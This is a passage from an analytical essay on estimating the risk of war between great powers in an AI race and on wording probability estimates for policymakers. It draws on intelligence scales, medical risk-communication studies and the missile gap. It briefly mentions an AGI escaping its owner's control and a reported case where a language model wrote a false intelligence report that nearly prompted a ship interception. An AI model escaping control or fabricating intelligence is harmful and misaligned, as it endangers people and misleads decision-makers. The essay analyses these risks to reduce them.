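The last mistake is to treat the ratio as fixed when states can react. Suppose a government plans to disperse its data centres, which should reduce the ratio in the dangerous years from 5 to 3. If nothing else changed, the ten-year chance of war, given a dangerous period, would fall from 8.6% to 5.8%. But a rival that saw its opportunity disappearing might be most tempted to attack during construction. If the ratio rose to 8 during two years of construction and then fell to 3 for the remaining three dangerous years, the chance would still be 8.6%.

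### What the National Academies concluded

The two National Academies reports are the most thorough official review of such methods. Hellman had called for leading scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, his proposal eventually led Congress to order the study. The committee did not produce an estimate because its task was only to examine the methods of risk analysis.

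The National Academies wrote that direct evidence about nuclear war is so scarce that an estimate of the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance". They saw more value in organising the problem, exploring scenarios and finding gaps in the evidence that could be filled. They concluded that Hellman's method of bracketing the risk between two bounds deserved further investigation but had not been widely tested.

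Each of the other methods the committee reviewed covers only part of the problem. Probabilistic risk assessment, the approach behind Hellman's chain of events, produces numbers with stated uncertainties, but only for the scenarios analysts have identified. Game theory accounts for an opponent's choices but requires analysts to know the opponent's goals and information. Models of first-strike stability compare how many weapons each side would have left if it struck first or second, and leave out nearly everything else that might start a war.

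The committee's conclusions suggest that estimates of relative risk may be more useful to a decision-maker than estimates of absolute risk, and easier to communicate. In the worked case, reducing the ratio from 5 to 3 cuts the overall ten-year risk by about a fifth whether the baseline is 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%, but the absolute reduction is 0.4, 1.1 or 3.1 percentage points respectively. The government could therefore be fairly confident about the proportional reduction while having little idea of the absolute one. The committee also noted that calculating a relative risk generally requires starting from an absolute one, but an error in the baseline affects both options and mostly cancels out.

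Even comparisons can be wrong. The National Academies think analysts are better at judging which of two nuclear sites is more secure than at estimating the chance of a theft at either. But thieves may exploit a weakness nobody thought of, each site may be better protected against a different threat, and guards may behave differently on the day of an inspection. Comparisons between ways of protecting data centres can go wrong in the same ways.

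A follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), examined how the US government analyzes nuclear risks. The committee found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was a qualitative tool at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Analysts there assess the risk that deterrence will fail against each nuclear-armed adversary and update the assessments daily. The command's staff briefed the president on them at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. However, the tool's official scope excluded accidental launches and emerging technologies, including AI. At the time of the study, the main American assessment of the risk of nuclear war therefore left out the effect that the ratio is meant to measure.

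Most officials relied instead on intelligence and their own judgement, or planned for the worst or most likely scenario. The National Academies criticise both habits. Intelligence agencies assess foreign threats but do not usually analyse how an adversary might respond to American choices, and planning for one or two scenarios leaves out the others. In the worked case, the most likely scenario has no dangerous period and a 3.0% chance of war, while the worse one has an 8.6% chance. Using either figure alone would misjudge the overall risk.

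### The case against a single number

Some critics object to combining these figures at all because the problem involves *deep uncertainty*, in which experts don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right or how likely its inputs are. The baseline in the worked case comes from a world without advanced AI, and the ratio comes from much smaller power shifts. Varying them within plausible limits gives a range from 1.2% to 23%, but that range holds only if the formula is right. If a decisive technology creates a new kind of danger instead of multiplying an old one, no choice of baseline or ratio will account for it, nor for a route to war that nobody has thought of.

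A precise figure may also hide these problems. The National Academies report that people can find precise estimates more trustworthy than ranges, which tempts analysts to leave out the uncertainty when it matters most. Critics prefer policies that work tolerably well across the whole range of estimates. Suppose a hotline costs $1 billion and reduces the probability of war by a hundredth of its value. If a war would cause $10 trillion in losses, the hotline would prevent $1.2 billion in expected losses even at the lowest estimate, so policymakers could approve it without agreeing on a probability.

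The usual reply, similar to Friedman's answer to Mattis, is that a decision implies a probability anyway. The $70 billion measure is worthwhile only if the ten-year chance of war is above 7%. A government that rejects it is acting as though the chance were lower, even if no one has written down a figure. Stating the threshold lets others criticise this judgement. It can also reveal inconsistencies, such as a government paying for one measure that is worthwhile only above 7% while refusing another that would be worthwhile at 2%.

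This reply proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, not that it is 5.2%. Even that inference can fail, since a government may reject a worthwhile measure for legal, political or budgetary reasons. Still, it is often easier to judge whether a probability is above 7% than to estimate its value. In the worked case, the middle estimate is below the threshold and the average is above it, so the decision depends mainly on how much weight the government gives the high case.

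## Words and numbers in reports to policymakers

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

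Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. The Board had agreed on a phrase without noticing that its members disagreed about how likely an attack was. No attack came, but a single outcome is not enough to determine whose estimate was best.

Ten years later, a similar phrase contributed to the Bay of Pigs disaster. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018) describes how President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to land there and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to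 take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He might have gone ahead even if he had been told 30%, but he would have known the risk.

Comparisons can be just as vague. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan, which he said offered "the best prospect for success". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that even the best option may have too small a chance of success to be worthwhile. President Obama needed to know how likely the plan was to succeed, but McChrystal had only ranked it against the alternatives.

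### From Kent's table to official scales

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched five terms to ranges of probability, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Kent stressed that even the lowest term left an appreciable chance that the event would happen. He also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify the word, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

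Some of Sherman Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought he was giving language a bogus precision. He eventually stopped trying to get the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) cites a review of declassified American estimates from 1964 to 1994, which found that the wording of 96% of the key judgements had no clear numerical equivalent.

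*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that intelligence organisations introduced rules for expressing probability after the failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, and that nearly all of them chose a standard list of terms. The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British government has a similar scale called the probability yardstick.

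| American terms | American band | British terms | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
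| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British bands have gaps between them, so no term covers an estimate of 7%. Kent would have disliked the term "realistic possibility", which starts at 40%. A British analyst who used it for a war with a 5% chance would overstate the risk at least eightfold, even though the phrase would be accurate in ordinary English.

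The American scale does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, but on matters such as annual training and complaints. Its list of current rules, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, in recent guidance, tells analysts to follow the directive.

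Analysts may not follow the directive closely. A former analyst who had written or edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used its framework. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* argues that the Trump administration has reshaped the intelligence agencies without changing any of the relevant laws, so the agencies may now apply the same rules differently. Readers also may not see the percentages. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

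### What the scales do to a small chance of war

On the British yardstick, a 5% chance of war and a 0.5% chance are both "remote". On the American scale, 5% is on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", while 0.5% is below the lowest band. An analyst would probably still call a 0.5% chance "almost no chance", since the scale has no lower term. The same term can therefore cover probabilities that differ tenfold. If a war would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $500 billion at 5% and $50 billion at 0.5%.

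This is a particular problem when describing the effect of a new technology. If AI raised the chance of war from 0.5% to 5%, British reports could use the same term for both. A rise from 4% to 6% is much smaller, but it would change the American term from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely".

The period an estimate covers also matters. A steady risk of 0.5% a year comes to 4.9% over ten years, and "remote" can describe both. A reader who remembers only the word won't know that the ten-year risk is almost ten times the one-year risk.

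In the worked case of a war between two great powers, the middle estimate was 5.2% over ten years, which is "very unlikely" on the American scale. The measure in that case costs $70 billion and would be worth $50 billion at the bottom of the "very unlikely" band and $200 billion at the top, so an official would need the number to decide whether to pay for it. Burdette and Demelash's abstract uses the word "low", which is not on either scale.

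### How much accuracy the words lose

Critics of numbers often argue that nobody can judge world politics finely enough for the extra detail to mean anything. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which 1,832 people answered 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each percentage forecast to the middle of a band and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Rounding would not have worsened the scores if the extra detail had been meaningless.

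| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven bands of the American scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands | 31.4% | 562% |

Most forecasters lost very little accuracy when they used the American scale. Vaguer wording reduced accuracy much more. A phrase such as "we assess that" implies only that a statement is probably true, which amounts to a scale with two bands. When analysts use "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence in place of a probability, they are in effect using a scale with three bands.

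The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good that even a small added error is a large percentage of them. A few questions with large losses also raised the averages. On the median question, the American scale made their scores only 1.7% worse.

These results are a poor guide to rare wars, because errors in very small probabilities hardly affect the Brier score. Suppose the true chance of a war is 0.5% and an analyst reports 3%, the middle of the lowest American band. The error adds only about 0.0006 to the expected score, compared with an average score of 0.153 for everyone in the study. Yet it makes the expected loss from war six times too high.

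It is less clear that anyone can tell a 0.5% chance from a 3% one. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts of 14% or less to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' scores got 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, scores got 3.4% worse on average but improved slightly on the median question. The best forecasters seem able to distinguish between small probabilities, while most others probably can't reliably. But even the best were forecasting an average of 76 days ahead, which is much easier than forecasting a war ten years away.

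### How readers interpret the terms

Readers often ignore official definitions. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, another review, by Dhami and Mandel, reports that people tend to interpret terms for low probabilities as higher than intended, and those for high probabilities as lower. People who read about a drug's side effects in words alone overestimated a 2% risk compared with those who also saw the number. Some physicians thought "possible" could cover a range of 63 percentage points. A report that gives war "almost no chance" may therefore alarm some readers more than intended.

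Wording also affects which outcome readers think about. "War is unlikely" makes them think of peace, while "there is a small chance of war" makes them think of war, even if they would put similar numbers on the two phrases. An analyst can therefore influence readers without changing the estimate, perhaps without meaning to.

The simplest remedy is to put the numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". This raised agreement between readers' interpretations and the official bands from 28% to 54% for the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In a test of the scale used by American intelligence agencies, agreement was 66% with the numbers and 32% without them. Letting readers click through to a table of definitions helped much less.

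Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers and the combination both produced better agreement than words alone, and helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones. Improving the range of probabilities assigned to each word also helps. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood the official American and British scales of the time less well than scales based on evidence about how readers interpret the terms. Even on a better scale, each word still covers a range, and 5 to 20% is a wide range for the chance of a war.

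Dhami and Mandel's 2021 review concludes that the benefits of giving probabilities as numbers outweigh the drawbacks. Numbers are harder to get from analysts, and readers who are bad at arithmetic may misunderstand them. Dhami and Mandel think training and practice can reduce both problems, whereas words are inherently vague. They also note that most people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers, which may explain why words are still used.

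### Objections to numbers

Intelligence officials have long worried that a percentage makes a guess look scientific. A 2007 US intelligence estimate explained that it used words because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If that is right, we would expect policymakers who see numbers to be too confident and too eager to act.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at or near the rank of colonel. Each official read about one or more proposed operations, with the probabilities given either in words or as equivalent percentages. In one version of a hostage rescue in Syria, for example, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. The officials then rated their support for the operation, their support for waiting for more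 information, and their confidence in their own judgement, each on a seven-point scale.

If anything, the numbers made officials more cautious. Among the 199 who considered only the hostage rescue, support for it averaged 4.5 with percentages and 5.3 with words, while support for waiting averaged 4.1 and 3.1. Among the other 208, who each considered three operations, percentages raised support for waiting by about 0.3 points, but the drop in support for acting was small enough to be due to chance. Numbers had no consistent effect on confidence.

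More caution does not necessarily mean better judgement, since numbers may have made officials think harder about the risk of failure, or they may simply have disliked basing a decision on numbers. The experiment also used moderate or high probabilities in decisions about using force, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings of war. An official who reads "2%" instead of "remote" might take the danger more seriously or stop worrying about it. People can also trust precise estimates more than ranges, as the National Academies points out, which is a reason to write "about 5%" instead of "5.2%" and to give the range as well.

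A second experiment found a more serious problem, which affects the people who make the estimates. The same 208 officials judged the chances that 40 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or a seven-term verbal scale. Friedman and colleagues converted the answers to a common form and found that officials who used percentages scored 13% worse. These officials were also more than three times as likely to give an answer in the lowest band, 0 to 14%. The same tendency could produce estimates of the probability of war that are too close to zero.

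The gap depends partly on how the researchers translated the words into numbers, and with one alternative translation it fell to 6%. It also came mostly from the officials who scored worst. Among those who scored better than the median, the gap was 3% and could have been due to chance. Training may help, since Friedman later found that two minutes of training reduced officials' overconfidence.

Analysts may also fear that a number will make them easier to blame. Someone who called a war "unlikely" can say afterwards that they never ruled it out, while "5%" looks like a mistake once the war has begun, even though one in twenty events given that probability should happen. However, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when an event happened despite a low forecast probability, forecasters kept more credibility if they had used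 a number. When the event did not happen, those who had used words had more credibility. An analyst who gives a small chance of war would therefore usually get more credit for using words, because war usually would not follow.

There is less evidence from real careers. Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that after intelligence failures, analysts got into trouble for neglecting uncertainty as often as for being too specific about it. A CIA officer who reviewed the book under the pen name Charles Heard replied that policymakers remember their own past too favorably. Their complaints about vague advice are therefore weak evidence that numbers would have helped. Kennedy's resentment of his advisers after the Bay of Pigs may be an example.

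The last common objection is *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they encounter. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by spinning a rigged wheel before asking people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An early estimate of the probability of war could similarly influence every later one, even if it was little more than a guess. The officials who saw percentages were more willing to wait for new information, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiment they took part in did not test whether new information would have changed their minds.

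As a precaution, analysts can write down their estimates separately before discussing them. Kent's Board would then have learned, before publishing anything, that its members' odds ranged from 20% to 80%. Someone still has to combine the estimates sensibly. After hearing similarly varied estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, Obama concluded that it was fifty-fifty, although Friedman thinks the estimates supported a chance of about two in three.

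### Probability and confidence

*Analytic confidence* is how well founded a probability judgement is, not how high the probability is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might put the chance of a war over AI within ten years at 2% but have low confidence in that figure, because the baseline rate of war comes from a world without advanced AI and the effect of AI is largely guesswork.

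A single good intelligence report might raise an analyst's 2% estimate for war to 10%. The chance of drawing the one black ball from an urn of fifty is also 2%, but nothing the analyst could learn about the urn would change that estimate much. Low confidence in the estimate for war means that it could easily change, not that the analyst thinks war is more or less likely than 2%.

Readers confuse probability with confidence partly because people use "confident" to state probabilities, as in "I'm 90% confident there will be no war." The two also depend on much of the same evidence. National Intelligence University (2024), part of the US government, illustrates this with two invented reports. One says with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, which is a plausible combination. The other says with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade,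 which makes no sense, presumably because near-certainty about an invasion requires good evidence.

An analyst can reasonably report a low probability of war with low confidence, but seldom a very high probability. Invasions are so rare that even an analyst who knows almost nothing about Sylvania should think one is unlikely tomorrow.

Official reports have also blurred the distinction between probability and confidence. In 2017 American agencies assessed that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 presidential election to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgement, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that the key judgements used none of the probability terms defined in the same report. Readers had to guess how likely each agency thought the judgement was to be true.

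The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. National Intelligence University found, in a paper covering events up to 2019, that this rule had not ended the confusion between the two. The agencies all based confidence mainly on the quality of their sources, but some also considered how many assumptions they had made or how hard the question was. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

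A label is less useful than an explanation of why confidence is low and what would change the estimate. With the invented figures from the worked case, a report might read:

> There is about a 5% chance that the two states will fight a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the next ten years. Plausible estimates range from about 1% to 23%. We have low confidence in this estimate because no past case involved a comparable technology. If either state came to expect that the other would gain a decisive advantage, we would raise the estimate to about 9%. If we became sure that neither state would come to expect this, we would lower it to about 3%.

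Readers can check whether these figures are consistent, because the 5% should be the average of the 9% and the 3%, weighted by how likely the analysts are to arrive at each. If the analysts expected to end up at 9% whatever they learned, they should have reported 9% already.

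## Presenting relative and absolute risk without misleading

A report can mislead with accurate numbers if it leaves some out. In the worked case of two great powers, a dangerous period in the AI race would raise the ten-year risk of war from 3.0% to 8.6%. A report could describe this as a near tripling of the risk or as an increase of less than six percentage points. A minister who hears only the first description will probably worry much more than one who hears only the second.

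### The evidence from medicine

Most research on whether to present relative or absolute risk comes from medicine. Suppose 10% of untreated people break a hip within three years, compared with 5% of people who take a drug. The relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is five percentage points. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 35 studies of how people respond to different formats.

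People found relative risk reductions more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations (95% interval 0.51 to 0.81). If their ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure found it more persuasive than about 75% of those who saw the absolute figure found theirs. People also perceived relative reductions as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, but the effect could be tiny (95% interval 0.03 to 0.79). People understood the two formats about equally well, and health professionals responded much as patients did.

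Some single studies found much larger gaps. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* describes a test in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman. When told that a drug would halve her risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years, 68% said they would take it. When told that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% said they would. The second version differed from the first in two ways, since it used absolute figures and mentioned survival instead of death.

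Readers who see only a relative risk have to guess the baseline. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this, using a story on the BBC News website about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some visitors read that eating mushrooms more than twice a week lowered the risk by 50%. Others read that about 9 in 100 people who did so developed the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who rarely ate mushrooms.

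Readers of the first version guessed the two absolute risks, and their median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100 were nearly right. But a typical reader's guess was off by 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower, whereas the typical reader of the second version remembered both figures exactly. Including the absolute figures did not make the story less interesting or harder to follow.

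The crowd may have guessed well because many people know someone with a failing memory. Nobody has comparable experience of wars between great powers, so guesses about such wars could be both widely scattered and wrong on average.

Reporting a relative risk without its baseline can cause serious harm. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) describes how a British drug safety committee warned in 1995 that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot). The risk had risen from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year.

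Doctors misread ratios too. In a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third misunderstood the claim that breast screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 25%. Most of them thought screening would save 250 women in every 1,000. The best estimate is about 1 in 1,000.

### How far it applies to security officials

The Cochrane review found no studies of policymakers, and none that measured actual behaviour. *Evidence based purchasing* (Fahey, Griffiths and Peters, 1995) may be the nearest test. It surveyed 182 members of English health authorities about whether to fund two programmes. Members were more willing to fund either programme when its results were presented as a relative reduction in risk. The presentation made more difference for breast screening, which aims to prevent the rarer outcome. Great-power wars are also rare, so presentation may make a large difference for them too.

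No published experiment seems to have given security officials the same risk of war in both relative and absolute terms. The medical studies of this choice mostly describe treatments, so they are better evidence about proposals to prevent a war than about warnings of one. In the worked case, one measure would cut the risk ratio in the dangerous years from 5 to 3. An agency seeking money for it could say that it would cut the ten-year risk of war by about a fifth. A sceptic in the finance ministry could say that it would lower the risk by 1.1 percentage points, or prevent one war in about ninety such decades.

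Officials may be harder to sway by wording than patients, because they can question the analyst and often already have firm views about the rival. Among doctors, clinical experience and existing opinions of a treatment seem to weaken the effect of wording. But Friedman found that national security officials share biases common among the public, even though they have strong incentives to judge uncertainty well, so wording may still sway them.

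Testing for this effect in officials would take only a small experiment. If the effect were as large as the Cochrane average for persuasiveness, fewer than 40 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Friedman's survey of officials had far more participants.

### Two opposite errors

"AI triples the risk of war" means very different things to different readers. Someone who puts the chance of a great-power war within ten years at 30% will conclude war is almost certain, while someone who puts it at 0.3% will conclude it is still very unlikely.

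Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are even less specific, writing that AI developments could "raise the odds of great-power conflict". The phrase covers a rise from 1% to 1.1% as well as one from 1% to 50%.

Calling a war "unlikely" can lead readers to take the risk too lightly, especially when the harm would be vast. In 2005, public health experts generally saw about a 10% chance that H5N1 bird flu would begin spreading efficiently between people within three years, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. Most people would call that unlikely, but the experts also expected the disease to kill about 15% of those who caught it, so it was well worth preparing for.

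Like the official terms for small probabilities, "unlikely" does not specify the period covered or whether the risk is rising. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* points out that a 7% risk of breast cancer is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime.

A percentage without a baseline can be just as reassuring. *Attitudes among Parents towards Return of Disease-Related Polygenic Risk Scores* describes parents' reactions to hypothetical genetic reports that gave a child a 2% chance of type 2 diabetes or a 9.1% chance of asthma. The network behind the reports defined both as high risk, but many parents thought they sounded low or average. The reports did not give the risk for other children, and one parent asked, "wouldn't everybody be 2%?" An official who reads only that the chance of war is 8.6% might similarly assume that it is always about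 that high.

### One estimate written three ways

An alarming version of the worked estimate might read:

> The race for advanced AI could nearly triple the risk of war between the two powers. For years at a time, war could be five times as likely as it is today. On some assumptions, the chance of war this decade is almost one in four.

A soothing version might read:

> War between the two powers remains very unlikely. The average chance is about 0.5% a year, and the most likely outcome is that AI makes no difference to that chance. The two countries have about a 95% chance of avoiding war over the next decade.

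Both versions are accurate. The first leaves out the 3.0% baseline and the 60% chance that the dangerous period never comes, and it gives only the highest plausible estimate. The second spreads the risk evenly over ten years, although five-sixths of it would fall within the five dangerous years if they came. It also gives the chance of peace, which makes changes in the risk look small.

A version that informs has to be longer. This one adds dates and assumptions to the earlier sample report, and names events that would change the estimate:

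> There is about a 5% chance that the two states will fight a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths between January 2027 and December 2036. Without advanced AI, we would put the chance at about 3%. We see a 40% chance that either government will spend about five of those years expecting the other to gain a decisive advantage from AI, which would raise the chance of war over the ten years to about 9%. Other reasonable assumptions give overall figures from about 1% to 23%. We have low confidence in the estimate because no past case closely resembles this one. The estimate depends mainly on our assumptions that the risk in normal times is about 0.3% a year and that fear of a decisive advantage would make war five times as likely. We would raise it if either government began to doubt that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, and lower it if both governments protected their data centres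 and agreed to tell each other about serious AI accidents.

The first sentence defines the event and the period, so that people in 2037 can agree on whether it happened.

The baseline comes next because it shows that more than half of the 5% has nothing to do with AI. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports that people see a risk as lower when they learn the baseline first and then how much something adds to it. Seeing the risk as lower is not always more accurate, but this order makes it hard to attribute the whole risk to AI.

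The conditional figure of 9% is meant for a government that later becomes convinced the dangerous period has begun. Without it, that government would still be planning for 5%. Showing the 40% beside it keeps readers from treating the 9% as the forecast.

Readers can see from the range how much the estimate depends on the inputs, and from the low confidence that the method itself may be wrong. Stating the main assumptions lets them substitute their own. For example, an official who thinks the normal risk is 1% a year instead of 0.3% can roughly triple the total.

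Governments can learn from the last paragraph what to watch for and what they could do about it. The paragraph also commits the analysts to changing their estimate if one side starts to doubt that its missiles would survive, or to explaining why they did not.

The ratio appears only among the assumptions, but it is worth including. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* cites evidence that relative effects in medicine are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones. If the same is true of war, an analyst could apply a ratio from one rivalry to another more safely than a difference in percentage points, which would need recalculating for each baseline.

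For a leader who will read only one sentence, the report could say, "We put the chance of war over the next ten years at about 5%, compared with 3% without advanced AI and 9% if either side comes to fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage."

*Communicating Uncertainty* recommends testing a message by asking a few people similar to its readers to paraphrase it. People can misunderstand even rain forecasts. They have a feel for what 70% means, but many are unsure whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of any measurable rain. Readers of a report on war might similarly take a 5% chance of war to mean the chance per year, or the chance of a nuclear war.

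### When the estimate changes the danger

A forecast of war can change what governments do. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will be decisive. Clark sees a dilemma between telling leaders how powerful AI may become, which could make them more willing to attack, and saying little in the hope that powerful AI brings stability once it arrives. He expects most people to think it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he does not consider that conclusive.

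Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a board game about the AI race. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Like other games, this one does not show how likely real governments are to do the same.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong, because governments react to it. Suppose the chance of war would be 4% if nobody published an estimate, and each percentage point in a published estimate adds 0.2 points to the risk by frightening governments. If analysts publish 4%, the chance becomes 4.8%. Only an estimate of 5% would still be correct after publication, because 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. If governments instead respond with precautions, so that each published point removes 0.2 points of risk, the correct figure is about 3.3%. In practice, analysts may not know whether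 publishing an estimate would raise or lower the risk.

One reply to Clark is that leaders will form beliefs about AI whatever analysts do. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported on the American military news site Defense One that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI appealed to the UN Security Council for international oversight of AI. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. If the people building the technology cannot persuade him, a paragraph in an intelligence report probably won't either. It could have more effect on an undecided leader.

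Ignorance can also be dangerous, because a government that does not realise how threatening its data centres look will not think to reassure anyone about them. But bad information may be worse than none. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. This is a reason to give leaders accurate estimates with honest statements of confidence, rather than simply more information.

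The most convincing reply is that a warning can name measures that lower the risk. In the worked case, suppose a warning frightens governments enough to raise the chance of a dangerous period from 40% to 60%. The overall chance of war then rises from 5.2% to 6.3%. But if the warning also persuades them to take precautions that cut the ratio in the dangerous years from 5 to 3, the overall chance falls to 4.7%. With those precautions, the warning would increase the overall chance of war only if it raised the chance of a dangerous period above about 79%.

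This reply depends on finding precautions that do not alarm the rival. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that a country look for weak points in its own AI industry and get better at tracing covert attacks, neither of which threatens anyone. He warns that other measures conflict, since a country cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival.

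*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Greater resilience should worry China less than the countermeasures, which could look like an attempt to disarm it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance alongside resilience. Some of this is possible even when leaders play down the danger. For example, Trump agreed with President Xi to set up a communication channel and a dialogue on AI, according to Common Dreams.

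Clark's dilemma also assumes that informing leaders means telling them AGI will be decisive. An accurate briefing would include Fearon's reasons for doubting this and explain that an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would endanger its owner if it escaped control. That danger should make a monopoly less attractive, though it would also give rivals another reason to want the project stopped. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. The dilemma is hardest to escape if AGI will be decisive and no available precaution would help much.

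### The missile gap

The United States had a similar problem in the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was far ahead.

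The United States did not attack, even though many Americans believed that a hostile rival was about to gain a large lead. But the fear helped justify a rapid expansion of American missile forces, which Kennedy continued after the evidence for a missile gap had begun to collapse. The expansion left the Soviet Union even further behind, and historians often cite this as one reason the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. If they are right, an exaggerated estimate of the danger helped cause the Cuban Missile Crisis.

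Correcting the estimate may have been dangerous too. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were superior, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his own. This gives Clark's worry some support. But Kennedy needed the right number to decide how many missiles to build, and his government could have used it without boasting about it. Analysts therefore have to consider how a rival would react to a published estimate, as well as what their own leaders need to know.

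### Who gains from a high or low estimate

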